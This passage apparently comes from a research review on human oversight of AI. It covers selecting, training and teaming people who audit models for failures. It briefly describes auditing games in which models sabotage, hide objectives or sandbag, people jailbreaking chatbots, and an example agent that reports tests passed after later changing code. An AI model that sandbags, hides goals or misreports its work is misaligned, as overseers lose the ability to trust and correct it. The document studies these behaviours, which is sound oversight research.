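The other strategy was to explain a failure and test the explanation. The program labeled "My best friend got married, but I wasn't invited" as positive. The expert suspected it would misread any sentence with a happy first half and an unhappy second half. The expert could test this explanation on many new sentences and might find that it was wrong, for instance because the program only reacted to the word "married".

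Rastogi and colleagues turned these strategies into fill-in-the-blank requests for the tool, then had six employees of a technology company use the tool for half an hour each. Three tested a sentiment program for bias, and three tested a chatbot based on GPT-3 for false answers.

| | Sentiment program | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures per person | 27.6 | 19.6 |
| From sentences the person wrote | 5.6 | 7.3 |
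| From the tool's variations on earlier tests | 11.6 | 5 |
| From requests based on categories or examples | 10.1 | 1.3 |
| From requests based on a sentence pattern, suited to testing an explanation | 0 | 6 |

In both tasks, participants found about 37% of the failures by using the experts' strategies. This doesn't show that the strategies made participants better auditors, because nobody did the same tasks without the strategies. Participants found 0.83 failures a minute on average, while people using an earlier version of the tool in a simpler setting had found between 0.6 and 2. Without the strategies, participants might have found just as many failures in other ways.

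Participants also tested very different topics. Of the 27 they created, only two overlapped. One participant saw a children's math book nearby and started with sums, and another tried a question they often typed into a search engine. As with the usability evaluators, two people who found the same number of failures could have found almost entirely different ones.

More experienced participants found more failures in the chatbot, but not in the sentiment program. With three people per task, the order of their results would match the order of their experience by chance one time in six, so this is very weak evidence that experience helps.

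The models in this study are now several generations old, and the auditor's job has changed. In the sabotage game, software devised the situations and ran the tests, while the person mainly decided which results to read and what they meant. Knowing what to test still matters, but people can now build much of that knowledge into the software before the audit begins.

### Novices and enthusiasts

People without this kind of expertise also find failures. DeVos and colleagues (2022) studied everyday users, who sometimes audit widely used algorithms informally and as a group. Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2023) found that novices who wrote instructions for a language model tested those instructions unsystematically. Rastogi and colleagues cite that study as evidence that writing good instructions takes expertise, which is one reason they gave participants ready-made requests.

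Enthusiasts can be unsystematic too. For *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 people who were trying to make language models misbehave in the weeks after ChatGPT appeared. They included professors, security testers, an artist and a cannabis farm worker. Many did it out of curiosity or for fun, and they borrowed freely from one another's attempts. One participant compared the activity to hacking at something with a machete. Inie and colleagues compare the participants' outlook to that of an alchemist, who mixes things together without a theory of why the mixture works.

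The researchers catalogued 12 strategies and 35 techniques from the interviews, but the study wasn't designed to test which ones work. They recruited people who were prominent in online discussions, so they heard mostly from people who had succeeded. People who tried the same things without success would have been less likely to be interviewed.

Inie and colleagues also summarize a study by Yu and colleagues in which 92 people tried to get around models' safety training. People without special training could succeed, but those who rated their knowledge of such techniques more highly tended to succeed more often. The sample is larger than in the other studies here, but self-rated knowledge could reflect practice, talent or confidence.

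Tinkering probably suits red teaming better than auditing. A red teamer needs only one harmful reply, can see immediately whether an attempt worked, and loses little if it fails. An auditor looking for a hidden objective may see dozens of odd replies and still have to rule out several explanations for them. Trying things at random can turn up a clue, as it did for some of the teams at Anthropic, but the auditor then needs a test to tell the explanations apart.

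### Which strategies have good evidence behind them?

Several strategies recur across these studies, with very different amounts of support.

| Strategy | Best evidence for it | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Read the most suspicious transcripts instead of relying on averages or summaries | One auditor identified two saboteurs that the automated report had missed (Treutlein and colleagues) | The saboteurs didn't try to hide |
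| Look in the training data for an explanation | All three successful teams found the documents there, from different starting points: the game's instructions, the model's habits and a fictional name (Marks and colleagues) | The data contained documents explaining the flaw |
| Run a test that separates two explanations | Training on one correct answer exposed Cedar (Taylor and colleagues) | A sound model also improved |
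| Collect odd behaviors and look for a common cause | Team 2 used its list of habits to find the documents (Marks and colleagues) | Odd but harmless habits misled the sandbagging team |
| Draw up categories of test from prior knowledge | Six experts worked this way (Rastogi and colleagues) | No comparison with people who didn't |
| Borrow and adapt other people's techniques | Red teamers described doing so (Inie and colleagues) | Nobody measured whether it helped |

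The evidence is clearest for reading transcripts, because the human auditor's conclusions differed from the automated report's even though both were based on the same material. But this compares a person with a summary, so we can't tell from it whether auditors who read the worst transcripts do better than auditors who spend their time some other way.

None of the studies makes that comparison for any of the strategies. Most of the support comes from asking what successful people did, which has the same weakness as explaining a programmer's success after the fact. The sandbagging game is a useful check. Its auditors also read transcripts, collected odd behaviors and compared the models with one they trusted, but after 160 hours the only model they cleared was a sandbagger.

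## Can good overseers be picked in advance?

An employer hiring an overseer can look at candidates' work history, test them or ask about their character. Researchers usually judge such predictors by their correlation with later performance, written r, which is 0 for no link and 1 for a perfect match. Even a weak predictor can help an employer with many applicants. If r is 0.2 and the employer hires the top-scoring fifth, the average hire will be better at the job than about 61% of applicants. If r is 0.4, the figure is about 71%.

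Few studies have measured these correlations for people who look for AI failures. Most of the evidence below comes from people who judge faces, text, luggage or medical images.

### Knowledge of the subject and experience with AI

The most direct evidence is for picking overseers by subject knowledge. In the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, better Python programmers caught more silent failures, while people who often gave work to AI agents did no better than others.

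A different kind of AI experience, working regularly with AI-written text, seems to matter a great deal for spotting such text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, gave freelancers 60 articles, half by journalists and half by the AI model GPT-4o. Four freelancers who did not use AI for writing caught 57% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged about 52% of the human ones, which is close to guessing. A fifth freelancer, who edited AI-written text every day, was almost perfect.

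The researchers then recruited four more people with backgrounds like the fifth freelancer's, and all four did about as well. Together, these five experts caught 93% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged 3% of the human ones, a d′ of about 3.3, compared with about 0.1 for the non-users. The non-users rated their confidence at 4.0 out of 5, nearly as high as the experts' 4.4.

Recruiting people by background worked all four times, which is a small but real test of selection. However, recognizing an AI's style is much easier than finding a mistake in its reasoning, so the result may not extend to oversight. The result may also differ from the coding experiment's because of how people use AI. An editor reads AI sentences closely, while someone who delegates a task to an agent may barely look at the result. If that is right, employers should ask candidates how much AI output they have corrected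 rather than how often they use AI.

This kind of expertise can also go out of date suddenly. One of the five experts caught between 87% and 100% of AI articles in the first three rounds. The same person caught only 17% of the articles written by a newer model, o1-pro, and none when the researchers prompted o1-pro to sound more human. The other four still caught at least 87%. An employer could not have predicted from the earlier scores which expert would fail, so overseers probably need retesting when the models change.

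### Reasoning and perceptual tests

People who are good at telling real faces from AI-generated ones tend to stay good at it. In *Domain-general object recognition predicts human ability to tell real from AI-generated faces*, Chow, McGugin and Gauthier (2025) showed 250 people 75 pairs of faces for about 1.5 seconds each and asked which face was real. When 100 of them repeated the test a week later, their two scores correlated at 0.70.

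Other measures predicted little of this skill. The ability to tell similar unfamiliar objects apart correlated with the face scores at 0.22, and experience with AI at −0.03. In a second group of 250, the correlation was 0.20 for object recognition and 0.08 for a mix of vocabulary, grammatical reasoning and spatial tests. The researchers used faces from an early generator because newer faces would have fooled almost everyone.

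Very strict selection helps somewhat. Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, tested people with exceptional face recognition, who had scored at least two standard deviations above average on three or more tests. Without training, they caught 41% of AI faces, compared with 30% to 31% for ordinary participants, so an employer who selected this strictly would still have overseers who missed most of the fakes.

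Skill with one kind of AI output may not carry over to another. In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026) had 172 people judge 40 faces and 40 voices. Face scores explained only about 2% of the variation in voice scores.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the voice test was so hard that people averaged only 54% correct. With 40 voices, chance alone would give people's d′ scores a standard deviation of about 0.40, and the actual standard deviation was 0.45. Most of the differences between people's scores were therefore probably luck, which no other test could have predicted.

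### Selection in baggage screening and medical imaging

Airports have used ability tests to hire the people who search X-ray images of luggage. In a 2006 study, Hardmeier, Hofer and Schwaninger examined a test with 256 images of bags, half of them containing a gun or a knife. Candidates had four seconds to judge each bag. The test used familiar weapons so that it would mainly measure whether people could recognize an object that was rotated, partly covered or surrounded by clutter.

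About a year after an employer used this test to hire 101 screeners, they were better at finding prohibited items than 453 colleagues hired without it. The advantage remained after the researchers adjusted for age and experience, and the hiring method accounted for about 7% of the remaining differences in performance. But the employer had not assigned applicants to the two hiring methods at random. The screeners hired with the test were newer, averaged 35 years old and were mostly male, while the others averaged 49 and were mostly female. Other changes in recruitment or training could explain part of the gap.

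The researchers also compared test scores with performance at work. Airports use software that inserts pictures of weapons into images of real passengers' bags and records whether the screener reacts. Over 17 months, scores on the ability test correlated at 0.41 with detection of these inserted weapons. Scores on a second test, which covered all kinds of prohibited items and was more like the job, correlated at 0.54. But working screeners took that second test, so it might be less useful for applicants who haven't yet learned what the items look like.

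General reasoning was more weakly linked to screening performance than visual processing was. In *Traditional Visual Search vs. X-Ray Image Inspection in Students and Professionals*, Hättenschwiler, Merks and colleagues (2019) tested how well 128 students and 112 professional screeners found guns and knives in bags. Performance had a correlation with reasoning test scores of 0.28 among students and 0.25 among professionals, compared with 0.40 and 0.39 for visual processing.

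The professional airport screeners were far better than the students at searching bags, but no better at finding a letter T among many Ls. Their advantage seems to come from knowing X-ray images rather than from being good at searching in general. Their scores were not significantly related to their years on the job. The airport had both selected and trained these screeners, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of their advantage came from selection and how much from training.

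Medical imaging offers similar evidence. Sunday, Donnelly and Gauthier (2017), in *Individual differences in perceptual abilities in medical imaging*, developed a chest X-ray test for people without medical training and confirmed that radiologists scored higher on it. Chow and colleagues cite studies in which object recognition predicted how well people found lung nodules and how quickly they learned to identify cancerous blood cells. In *Using global feedback to induce learning of gist of abnormality in mammograms*, only some novices learned to sense that a breast X-ray was abnormal. A hospital might therefore learn more by giving applicants a short trial of the work than by testing their eyesight or reasoning. The hospital would have to follow the applicants into practice to know whether the trial picks better radiologists.

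Perceptual tests make the most sense for choosing overseers when the AI produces images or video. Someone who reads an agent's transcript needs to notice a false claim or an untested assumption, and the ability to recognize a rotated knife has little to do with that.

### A doubtful disposition

Personality questionnaires have a modest record of predicting who will be good at checking, which weakens the case for choosing AI overseers for their skepticism. *XRIndex* presents a short questionnaire, based on a scale for attention to detail, that explained at most 7% of the differences in how well people found threats in X-ray images. Applicants could also guess which answers sound careful and give those.

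Professional standards call for financial auditors to be skeptical. Hurtt's 30-question scale, published in *Development of a Scale to Measure Professional Skepticism* (2010), covers six traits, including a questioning mind, willingness to suspend judgment and the confidence to resist other people's claims. Quadackers, Groot and Wright found in *Auditors' Professional Skepticism* (2014) that a simple measure of distrust predicted auditors' skeptical judgments better than Hurtt's scale did, especially when the risk was high.

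Skeptical judgments are not necessarily correct, though. A questionnaire about doubt may predict how readily a person raises an alarm (their criterion) without predicting how well they tell failures from correct outputs (their sensitivity), so an employer who selects on it could get only more alarms.

Confidence is an even worse guide. In the experiment by Ivory and colleagues, people who were more confident about faces tended to be more confident about voices, and confidence ratings for one explained 66% of the variation in ratings for the other. Accuracy with faces, however, barely predicted accuracy with voices. An interviewer impressed by a candidate's confidence may be responding to a stable trait that has little to do with finding failures.

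### Personal experience of the harm

People who have suffered a form of prejudice may know where to look for it in an AI. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* reports on 20 students and graduates of South Korea's regional universities, whom many people there regard as inferior. They tried to make chatbots express this prejudice and, by their own ratings, succeeded in 52 of 82 attempts.

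One participant, a private tutor, had heard that parents in certain neighborhoods wanted only tutors from prestigious universities. The tutor asked the chatbot to play a parent who interviews a graduate of a regional university and then gossips about the graduate to a friend. Someone who had never faced this prejudice might not have thought of this scenario.

However, all 20 participants belonged to the targeted group, and the researchers gave everyone optional attack templates. We therefore can't tell whether outsiders with the same templates would have done worse.

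Participants who were more sensitive to bias also reported more successes, with a correlation of 0.49. But each participant judged their own attempts, so someone quick to see bias would have counted more successes even if the chatbot had replied the same way to everyone.

The paper also cites earlier work in which members of a targeted group rated the same conversations as more harmful than outsiders did. They may have recognized real harm that outsiders missed, or required less evidence before calling something harmful. Researchers could normally separate these explanations by comparing both groups' ratings with the right answers. But with stereotypes, the targeted group's view is arguably part of the right answer, which makes it hard to define sensitivity to real harm.

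Selecting people for this experience also has a drawback, because participants were significantly more distressed after the 45-minute session than before it. Five reacted strongly enough that the researchers recommended follow-up support.

### When past performance predicts later performance

A track record can help identify good forecasters. In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015), Mellers, Stone and colleagues analyzed predictions by 743 people about 199 world events over two years. Forecasters' accuracy was surprisingly consistent over time, and those with greater reasoning ability, political knowledge and open-mindedness tended to be more accurate.

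Tetlock and Gardner's book *Superforecasting* (2015) reports a correlation of about 0.65 between forecasters' accuracy in one year and the next. Roughly 70% of those in the top 2% stayed there the following year. That consistency is impressive, but an employer who hired the whole top group would still have seen almost a third of them drop out of the top 2% within a year.

Lie detection is a counterexample, because people barely differ in how well they do it. Bond and DePaulo's *Individual Differences in Judging Deception* (2008) combined 247 samples of people judging whether strangers were telling the truth. After the researchers removed the effect of chance, the standard deviation in people's ability was less than one percentage point. People differed more in how readily they believed others. Someone who judges 14 of 20 statements correctly may look gifted, but can expect to get only about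 10 right on a second test.

Overseers have some advantages over the people in those experiments, who had to judge strangers on the spot without special aids. An overseer can run the code, check a source or repeat a question. Some people may be consistently better than others at choosing what to check.

### Testing candidates on the work itself

In a work-sample test, candidates do a small piece of the job. A candidate for overseer reviews a mix of sound AI output and output with planted failures. The employer scores how many of the failures the candidate catches and how often they flag sound output by mistake.

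The *EduPanel* study offers a model for scoring candidates, although it tested people's oversight of an AI judge and was not designed for hiring. A candidate who judged the same 26 planted errors and 80 sound scores and matched the experts' d′ of 1.13 would still have a margin of error of about 0.6 either way. A second candidate with a d′ of 1.6 might therefore be better, or might have scored higher by chance.

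An employer should also record what candidates do about a failure, because an overseer who notices a problem but lets it pass hasn't prevented it. Dong and colleagues found that the experts often disagreed with a planted error but left their own rating unchanged. The experts revised 21% of their ratings where the AI was wrong and 17% where it was right.

How long the test must be depends on its reliability, the correlation we would expect between people's scores on two equivalent versions. If a single task has reliability r₁, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of a test with k such tasks:

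rₖ = k·r₁ ÷ [1 + (k − 1)·r₁]

Suppose one planted failure has a reliability of 0.15 and the employer wants 0.8, a common target. Solving for k gives

k = 0.8 × (1 − 0.15) ÷ [0.15 × (1 − 0.8)] ≈ 22.7

so the test needs about 23 planted failures. Participants in the coding experiment spent nearly 8 minutes on the average silent failure, which gives a sense of the time involved.

| Planted failures | Reliability if one task has 0.15 | Reliability if one task has 0.30 | Time at 8 minutes each |
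|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 8 minutes |
| 2 | 0.26 | 0.46 | 16 minutes |
| 5 | 0.47 | 0.68 | 40 minutes |
| 10 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1 hour 20 minutes |
| 23 | 0.80 | 0.91 | about 3 hours |
| 50 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 6 hours 40 minutes |

Adding an equal number of sound tasks could double these times. The value of 0.15 is only an illustration, but it isn't too pessimistic. Among the 35 people in the coding experiment with two usable results, the correlation between fixing the first silent failure and fixing the second was about 0.11. With a correlation that low, a test would need about 33 planted failures. But with so few people, the true correlation could be anywhere from zero to about 0.4.

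The formula assumes that every task measures the same skill equally well. A test with several kinds of failure would be more like the actual job but would probably need more tasks, because a person who is good at finding one kind may be poor at finding another.

Employers can save time by using a short test to drop the weakest candidates, then testing the people they hire by planting failures in their everyday work, as airports test screeners with planted weapons. This spreads the remaining test tasks over weeks and gives the employer a chance to correct a bad choice.

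### From planted failures to natural ones

A candidate who finds planted failures may be worse at finding natural ones. The person who writes the test tends to plant failures they can imagine, and candidates may learn to recognize that person's style. Candidates also know that the test contains something to find.

Real failures are usually much rarer than those in a test where half the items are flawed. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* reports that screeners detect fewer threats when threats are rare because they become less inclined to report one. Such a test is therefore a poor guide to how readily a candidate will report failures at work (their criterion). It should be a better guide to how well they can tell flawed items from sound ones (their sensitivity), provided that the planted failures are as hard to see as the natural ones.

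Even the airport studies leave this question open. Hardmeier and colleagues showed that tests with planted weapons predicted how well screeners found other planted weapons. They couldn't check whether the scores also predicted how well screeners found real ones, because real weapons are rare and nobody knows how many the screeners missed.

An employer can slightly improve on a test that uses only planted failures by saving old transcripts and code in which a natural failure was discovered later, perhaps through a customer's complaint. Candidates could search both kinds, and the employer could check whether the same people do well on each. The old cases would still leave out failures that nobody has found.

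## Can people be taught to find failures?

An employer who can't hire enough good overseers may have to train some. Practice alone might be enough, but we can't tell from the improvement between rounds in the coding experiment with silent failures, because everyone had the same practice and feedback. Controlled studies of training are a better guide to what works. The evidence below comes from students and programmers who looked for faults in ordinary code, so it may not apply to overseers of AI.

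### Four kinds of debugging lesson

*Context-Specific Instruction* (Zhang, Roy and Arnaoudova, 2025) compared four ways of teaching 44 computer science students to find bugs. The students came once a week for four weeks and once more after a three-week break. They worked on real programs. In each one, the researchers had changed one statement so that the program still ran but gave a wrong result. To get credit, a student had to name the exact statement, not just the function it was in, and describe what was wrong with it.

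| Group | First step in its instructions | Average correct over five tests |
|---|---|---|
| No instructions | None | 45% |
| General guidelines | Get a quick overview of the code | 42% |
| Detailed steps | Start where the program starts, follow its flow and note the main functions | 48% |
| Detailed steps with examples | The same, with the names of the files, lines and functions to look at | 84% |

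For a route-finding program, the last group's instructions named the function that chose the route. They told students to follow its main loop and watch how the program updated the score of each possible route. This narrowed the search to a few dozen lines of code without revealing which one was faulty.

Before any instruction, the groups found 30% to 40% of the bugs. After one session, the group with examples found 80% and the others between 20% and 44%. The group with examples also took 13 minutes on average, compared with 27 to 31 for the others. The group with general guidelines did worse on its first test after the lesson than it had before. That drop could easily be chance, but students in the group said they had trouble turning the advice into actions.

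### Learning or assistance?

In each session, students practiced on one program with instructions, and the researchers then showed them the bug. Afterward, the students took a test on a different program without the instructions. The group with examples had therefore learned something it could use on new code. If students had kept their instructions during the tests, the result would show only that people find bugs faster when someone tells them where to look.

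It is less clear how long the learning lasts. The group still found 80% of the bugs after the three-week break, but the students had practiced with the instructions again that day before the test. To measure what they remembered, the researchers would have had to test them before that practice.

The students may also have learned only how to find bugs in one kind of code. All the bugs were in the middle of a calculation, and the examples directed students to that kind of code. One student described learning to skip most of a program and go to "the logical parts similar to what I practiced last time". This habit works well when new faults resemble the practice ones, but a reviewer who has it could miss a fault in the code that reads a file or checks a password.

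Every group saw the answer after each practice task. The group without instructions found 36% of the bugs before the first practice task and 38% in the last test, so practice and feedback alone seem to have barely improved its accuracy. Feedback may have mattered more in the coding experiment because it showed people that they had missed something, whereas Zhang's students knew from the start that every program contained exactly one bug. If so, feedback does more to make people suspicious than to teach them what to look for.

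Each group had about ten students and each test had one bug, so a score of 80% means about eight students found it. Zhang and colleagues estimate that they could reliably detect differences of 20 to 25 percentage points, but the usual calculation for groups of this size gives about 50. After they corrected for multiple comparisons, the group with examples was significantly more accurate than the guidelines group in the first session and than the group without instructions in the third. No difference in accuracy was significant after the three-week break. Still, the group with examples had the highest score in all five sessions, which would be surprising if the examples had no effect.

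### Knowing a strategy without using it

An employer may not care whether overseers remember a procedure, as long as they can keep it on the screen. LaToza, Arab and colleagues (2019), in *Explicit Programming Strategies*, tested this kind of support with 28 students and professional developers. The participants had half an hour to find a bug in a web game, in which a snake moved only diagonally instead of responding to the keyboard. Half of them worked in their own way. The other half followed a written strategy for searching backward:

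1. Find the lines that draw the faulty picture on the screen.
2. Check whether each line ran and whether it was correct.
3. If a correct line used a wrong value, find the line that produced the value, and repeat.

A tool showed the developers one step at a time and stored the lines and values they had noted.

Developers with the written strategy made significantly more progress. Of the 14 people who searched backward, nine found the bug or fixed it. Of the 16 who searched forward from the keyboard input, three found it and none fixed it. A few people searched in both directions.

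Seven of the people who searched forward had said before the task that they knew how to search backward, which was the better strategy. Across the experiment, people who already knew the strategy did not do significantly better than people who didn't, but having the steps on the screen made a clear difference. An overseer might likewise know that an agent's claims need checking against its actions and still read the transcript from top to bottom.

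The researchers ran more than 15 trial sessions before their instructions were clear enough. In an early version, they gave people the strategy as plain text. Some lost their place while switching between the text and the code, and others drifted back to their usual habits. A company that hands its overseers a page of good advice shouldn't expect the same effect.

The support also had a drawback for one developer, who reported becoming "hesitant to trust my instinct on things". In a second task, developers had to build a feature that suggested words as the user typed. Those given the strategy, which told them to write tests first, wrote more tests than those working in their own way, but did not meet significantly more of the requirements. The number of tests would therefore have overstated how well the strategy worked.

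Even the success with the snake game depended on the strategy suiting the bug. LaToza and colleagues point out that a forward search could be better when the fault is close to where the program reads its input.

Teaching people to use a strategy without constant support seems harder. *Teaching Explicit Programming Strategies to Adolescents* (Ko, LaToza and colleagues, 2019) describes a five-week summer course on making games, with 17 teenage students. The instructors demonstrated a debugging strategy, which was to list every line that might be causing the problem, check each one, and edit the program only after finding the cause. When a student asked for help, the instructors first asked what strategy the student was using.

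The students saw the value of the strategy, and one said it "forces us to actually look at our code". But at the end of the course only 13% preferred it, while 33% preferred guessing and editing and another 33% asking for help. Many went back to trial and error even when they knew a systematic search would work better. They also found the steps hard to remember without the tool.

Some students had trouble with the strategy's first step, thinking of possible causes. A student who can't identify a suspicious line has no list to work through. Inexperienced overseers have the same problem when they get the common advice to "think about how the agent might have failed."

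Students who embraced the strategy added more features to their games. But that link also depended on how well they knew the programming language and how much they relied on help, and the course had no control group. Ko and colleagues concluded that students may need more explicit teaching on how to choose a strategy and notice when it isn't working.

### Does the skill carry over to other work?

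In the early 1980s, some educators hoped that children who learned to program would become better at planning and solving problems in general. Education Week (1983) reported on two experiments in which Roy Pea tested this idea with Logo, a programming language designed for children. Students used a map of a classroom to plan a set of chores, such as cleaning the blackboard and moving furniture. Those who had learned Logo did not make more efficient plans or revise them better than those who hadn't, and they made the same types of decisions. The results were the same in both age groups he tested and in a second year of research.

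Another research team had more success by teaching debugging directly. They first worked out which steps and knowledge debugging requires. In two ordinary Logo courses, they found that students did not discover effective debugging methods for themselves. They then taught the steps explicitly, and in two further studies students could use them on debugging tasks outside programming. For example, a child might have to find the mistake in a set of written directions.

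The two sets of results are compatible. Pea looked for a side effect of learning to program, and planning chores is quite different from writing Logo. The other team taught one skill and tested the same skill on new material. By analogy, an overseer who has learned to trace a wrong total back through a spreadsheet might quickly learn to trace a false claim back through an agent's transcript. There is less reason to expect a programming course to make someone better at auditing a chat assistant.

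People may carry a method over to a new subject but lack the knowledge needed to apply it there. Someone can trace a claim in a contract back to the right clause and still not know that the clause is unenforceable. Zhang's study also tested students on tasks close to what they had practiced, with new programs but the same language and kind of bug.

### A reminder and a checklist

Code reviewers' work is closer to an AI overseer's, since they judge work that may have nothing wrong with it. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) asked 150 people, most of them working software engineers, to review a change to a program. The change had two security flaws. It put users' sensitive information into an error message, and it protected passwords with MD5, an old method that attackers can break quickly. The researchers randomly assigned the reviewers to four groups.

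| What reviewers received | Found the exposed information | Found the weak password protection |
|---|---|---|
| No special instructions | 3% | 21% |
| A request to look for security problems | 46% | 61% |
| The request and a general security checklist | 46% | 57% |
| The request and a short checklist tailored to this code | 46% | 68% |

Asking people to look for security problems made a very large difference. Neither checklist added a significant improvement, although the researchers had written the short one with these two flaws in mind.

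Studies of training need to separate what a course teaches from the effect of simply asking people to look for failures. Suppose a company runs a two-day course on security flaws and its reviewers then catch three times as many. A one-line email reminding them to look for such flaws might have had the same effect. To show that the course taught them something, researchers have to compare them with a group that gets only the email.

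Reviewers' comments help explain why the checklists added so little. Some reviewers went back to the code after reading an item and found a flaw they had overlooked. Others didn't know enough to use the item. One wrote, "I wasn't aware that MD5 was this vulnerable". Even if the checklist led that reviewer to the right line, they wouldn't have known it was wrong.

Only one reviewer in the group without special instructions found the exposed information. This person worked at a bank that warns its staff about sensitive data, such as card numbers, appearing in logs. This single case suggests that people can learn to notice a specific kind of failure without being asked to look for it that day.

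Catch rates alone can't show whether the request made reviewers better at telling faulty code from sound code or only more willing to flag code. The request may also have drawn their attention away from other kinds of fault. Similarly, an overseer reminded about one type of AI failure could raise more false alarms or miss other types of failure.

The results for checklists and guidance were less encouraging in another experiment. Seventy developers at an outsourcing company in India reviewed three code changes in their own way, with a checklist, or with a tool that led them through a checklist step by step. On average, they found about 13% of the defects in the small change, and 8% and 2% in the two larger ones. The step-by-step tool seemed to help with the small change, and the ordinary checklist with one of the larger ones, but the researchers found no strong overall effect. Developers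 using the step-by-step tool took about half an hour longer on average.

Most of these developers rarely reviewed code, and many could not correctly answer questions about what the code did. A reviewer who doesn't understand a function can't tell whether it meets an item on a list. The low scores also make the comparison less informative, because when nearly everyone finds almost nothing, the results may not show a benefit even if the help was useful.

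Older research on formal code inspection is also mixed. In some experiments, reviewers who followed a set procedure for reading the code found more defects than those who used a checklist, and in others they did not. Braz and colleagues also cite conflicting results on whether reviewers find more defects with a checklist than without any aid.

### General methods and specific examples

Reminders and search procedures mainly help people reach a fault, not recognize it. That was enough for many of Braz's reviewers, who knew what a security flaw looked like but hadn't been looking for one. It did little for reviewers who didn't know about MD5, or for teenagers who couldn't think what might be causing a bug.

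Examples can help by showing both what a suspicious place looks like in real material and what checking it involves. This may be why Zhang's students learned much more from instructions that mentioned particular functions than from the same steps without them.

General methods can still help. In an experiment with school pupils, *Improving Debugging Skills in the Classroom* (Michaeli and Romeike, 2019) compared a group taught a systematic debugging process with a control group that continued with debugging exercises. The taught group's debugging and confidence both improved significantly compared with the control group's. Extra practice can't explain the difference, because the control group was practicing too.

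This seems to conflict with the poor results of Zhang's guidelines group. One possible reason is that Michaeli and Romeike gave their pupils a lesson, while Zhang's students received three short written steps and had to work out how to apply them. The pupils may also have started with less of a method, and so had more to gain from any method. The two experiments differ in too many ways to show whether either explanation is right.

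Zhang's most successful group also received the full general procedure, plus examples at each step. Its results therefore support combining the two, but can't show whether examples would work without a procedure.

For someone learning to review a coding agent's work, the three levels of instruction might look like this:

- **General advice:** Check that the agent's final report is accurate.
- **Steps:** List each claim in the report. Find the step in the transcript that supports it, then check whether anything the agent did later could have made it untrue.
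- **Worked example:** The report says that all tests passed. The agent last ran the tests at step 31, and they did pass. At step 34 it changed the function that calculates refunds, and it never ran the tests again. The claim needs a new test run.

An overseer who has seen only the general advice might look for the word "passed", find it at step 31 and move on. The example shows why the order of the steps matters. But an overseer taught with this example alone might learn to check only claims about tests.

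Teaching overseers to find one kind of failure helps more when that kind is common. Suppose overseers catch 40% of all failures, and a course raises this to 80% for one kind that makes up 30% of the total. If they still catch 40% of the rest, their overall catch rate rises to 52% (0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 40%). If the course also draws their attention away from other failures, so that they catch only 30% of those, the overall rate is 45%. A test that covered only the kind of failure taught in the course would show the same rise, from 40% to 80%, in both cases.

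Examples also go out of date. One expert's ability to spot AI-written articles declined when a newer model came out. A course built around the mistakes of last year's models could leave overseers confident in output that lacks those mistakes but has others. Tracing a claim to its evidence should stay useful for longer, so it makes sense to keep teaching that procedure and replace the examples.

### How to test a course for overseers

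A good test of a course would avoid several weaknesses of these studies. Researchers would randomly assign overseers to take the course or spend the same time practicing, and would give both groups the same reminder about what to look for. They would test everyone a few weeks later, without a refresher or any course materials on the screen. The test would include sound work and some kinds of failure that the course had not covered.

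It would also need enough people. Suppose untrained overseers catch a share p₁ of the planted failures and trained ones catch p₂. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group must make about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

independent judgments of planted failures. If training raises the catch rate from 40% to 55%, n is about 170. For a rise from 40% to 90%, it is only about 10, which is why a study as small as Zhang's can reliably detect only very large effects.

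A study needs fewer people if each person judges several failures, but doubling the failures per person doesn't halve the number of people, because one person's results tend to be similar. If the correlation between a person's results on any two failures is 0.15, and each person judges m failures, each group needs about n × [1 + 0.15(m − 1)] ÷ m people, where n is the number needed if each person judges only one failure.

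| Planted failures per person | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 1 | 170 |
| 5 | 55 |
| 10 | 40 |
| 20 | 33 |

Increasing the number of planted failures each person reviews from one to ten reduces the number of people needed in each group by 130. Going from ten to twenty reduces it by only seven more and doubles the time each person spends on planted failures. Few companies have 80 overseers to spare for an experiment, but a company that already plans to train all its overseers could randomly choose which half takes the course first. Once the first half had finished, both halves would review the same planted failures, and then the second half would take the course.

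## How much can tools, teams and working conditions make up for individual skill?

An employer can't make every overseer an expert, but it can put several people on the same work, improve their working conditions or give them better software tools. Most of the evidence on teams and rare failures comes from other fields. The evidence on tools comes from AI oversight, though some of those studies tested AI auditors instead of people.

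### What more reviewers add

In 1993, Jakob Nielsen and Thomas Landauer proposed a formula for how many usability problems a group of evaluators will find in a product:

found = N[1 − (1 − λ)^i]

If each evaluator has a chance λ of finding any given problem, then i evaluators all miss it with probability (1 − λ)^i. In the projects that Nielsen and Landauer studied, λ averaged about 0.31. At that rate, five evaluators find about 84% of the problems, which is the basis of the popular advice that five test users are enough.

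The formula assumes that every problem is equally easy to find and that evaluators find problems independently. The coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues shows why the first assumption matters. Participants fixed the easiest silent failure (in the billing task) 75% of the time and the hardest (in the class-time task) 8% of the time.

| | One reviewer | Five independent reviewers |
|---|---|---|
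| Billing flaw | 75% | 99.9% |
| Class-time flaw | 8% | 34% |
| Average for the two flaws | 41.5% | 67% |
| Formula applied to the average rate | 41.5% | 93% |

Someone who put the average rate into the formula would expect five reviewers to find 93% of such flaws. They would really find 67%, because the extra reviewers mostly find the billing flaw again. Two reviewers are enough for a 94% chance of catching the billing flaw, while a 90% chance of catching the class-time flaw takes 28. (The 8% is one success in 12 attempts, so the true rate could be anywhere from under 1% to nearly 40%.)

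The team's own results can hide this. If all five reviewers report the billing flaw and nothing else, their agreement makes the review look complete.

Even so, one reviewer is often far too few. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a review of research on automated science, cites a trial of scientific peer review in which 522 reviewers each found an average of 2.6 of nine major errors. By the formula, three such reviewers would together find nearly six if the errors were equally hard to find and the reviewers shared no blind spots.

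### Reviewers who search differently

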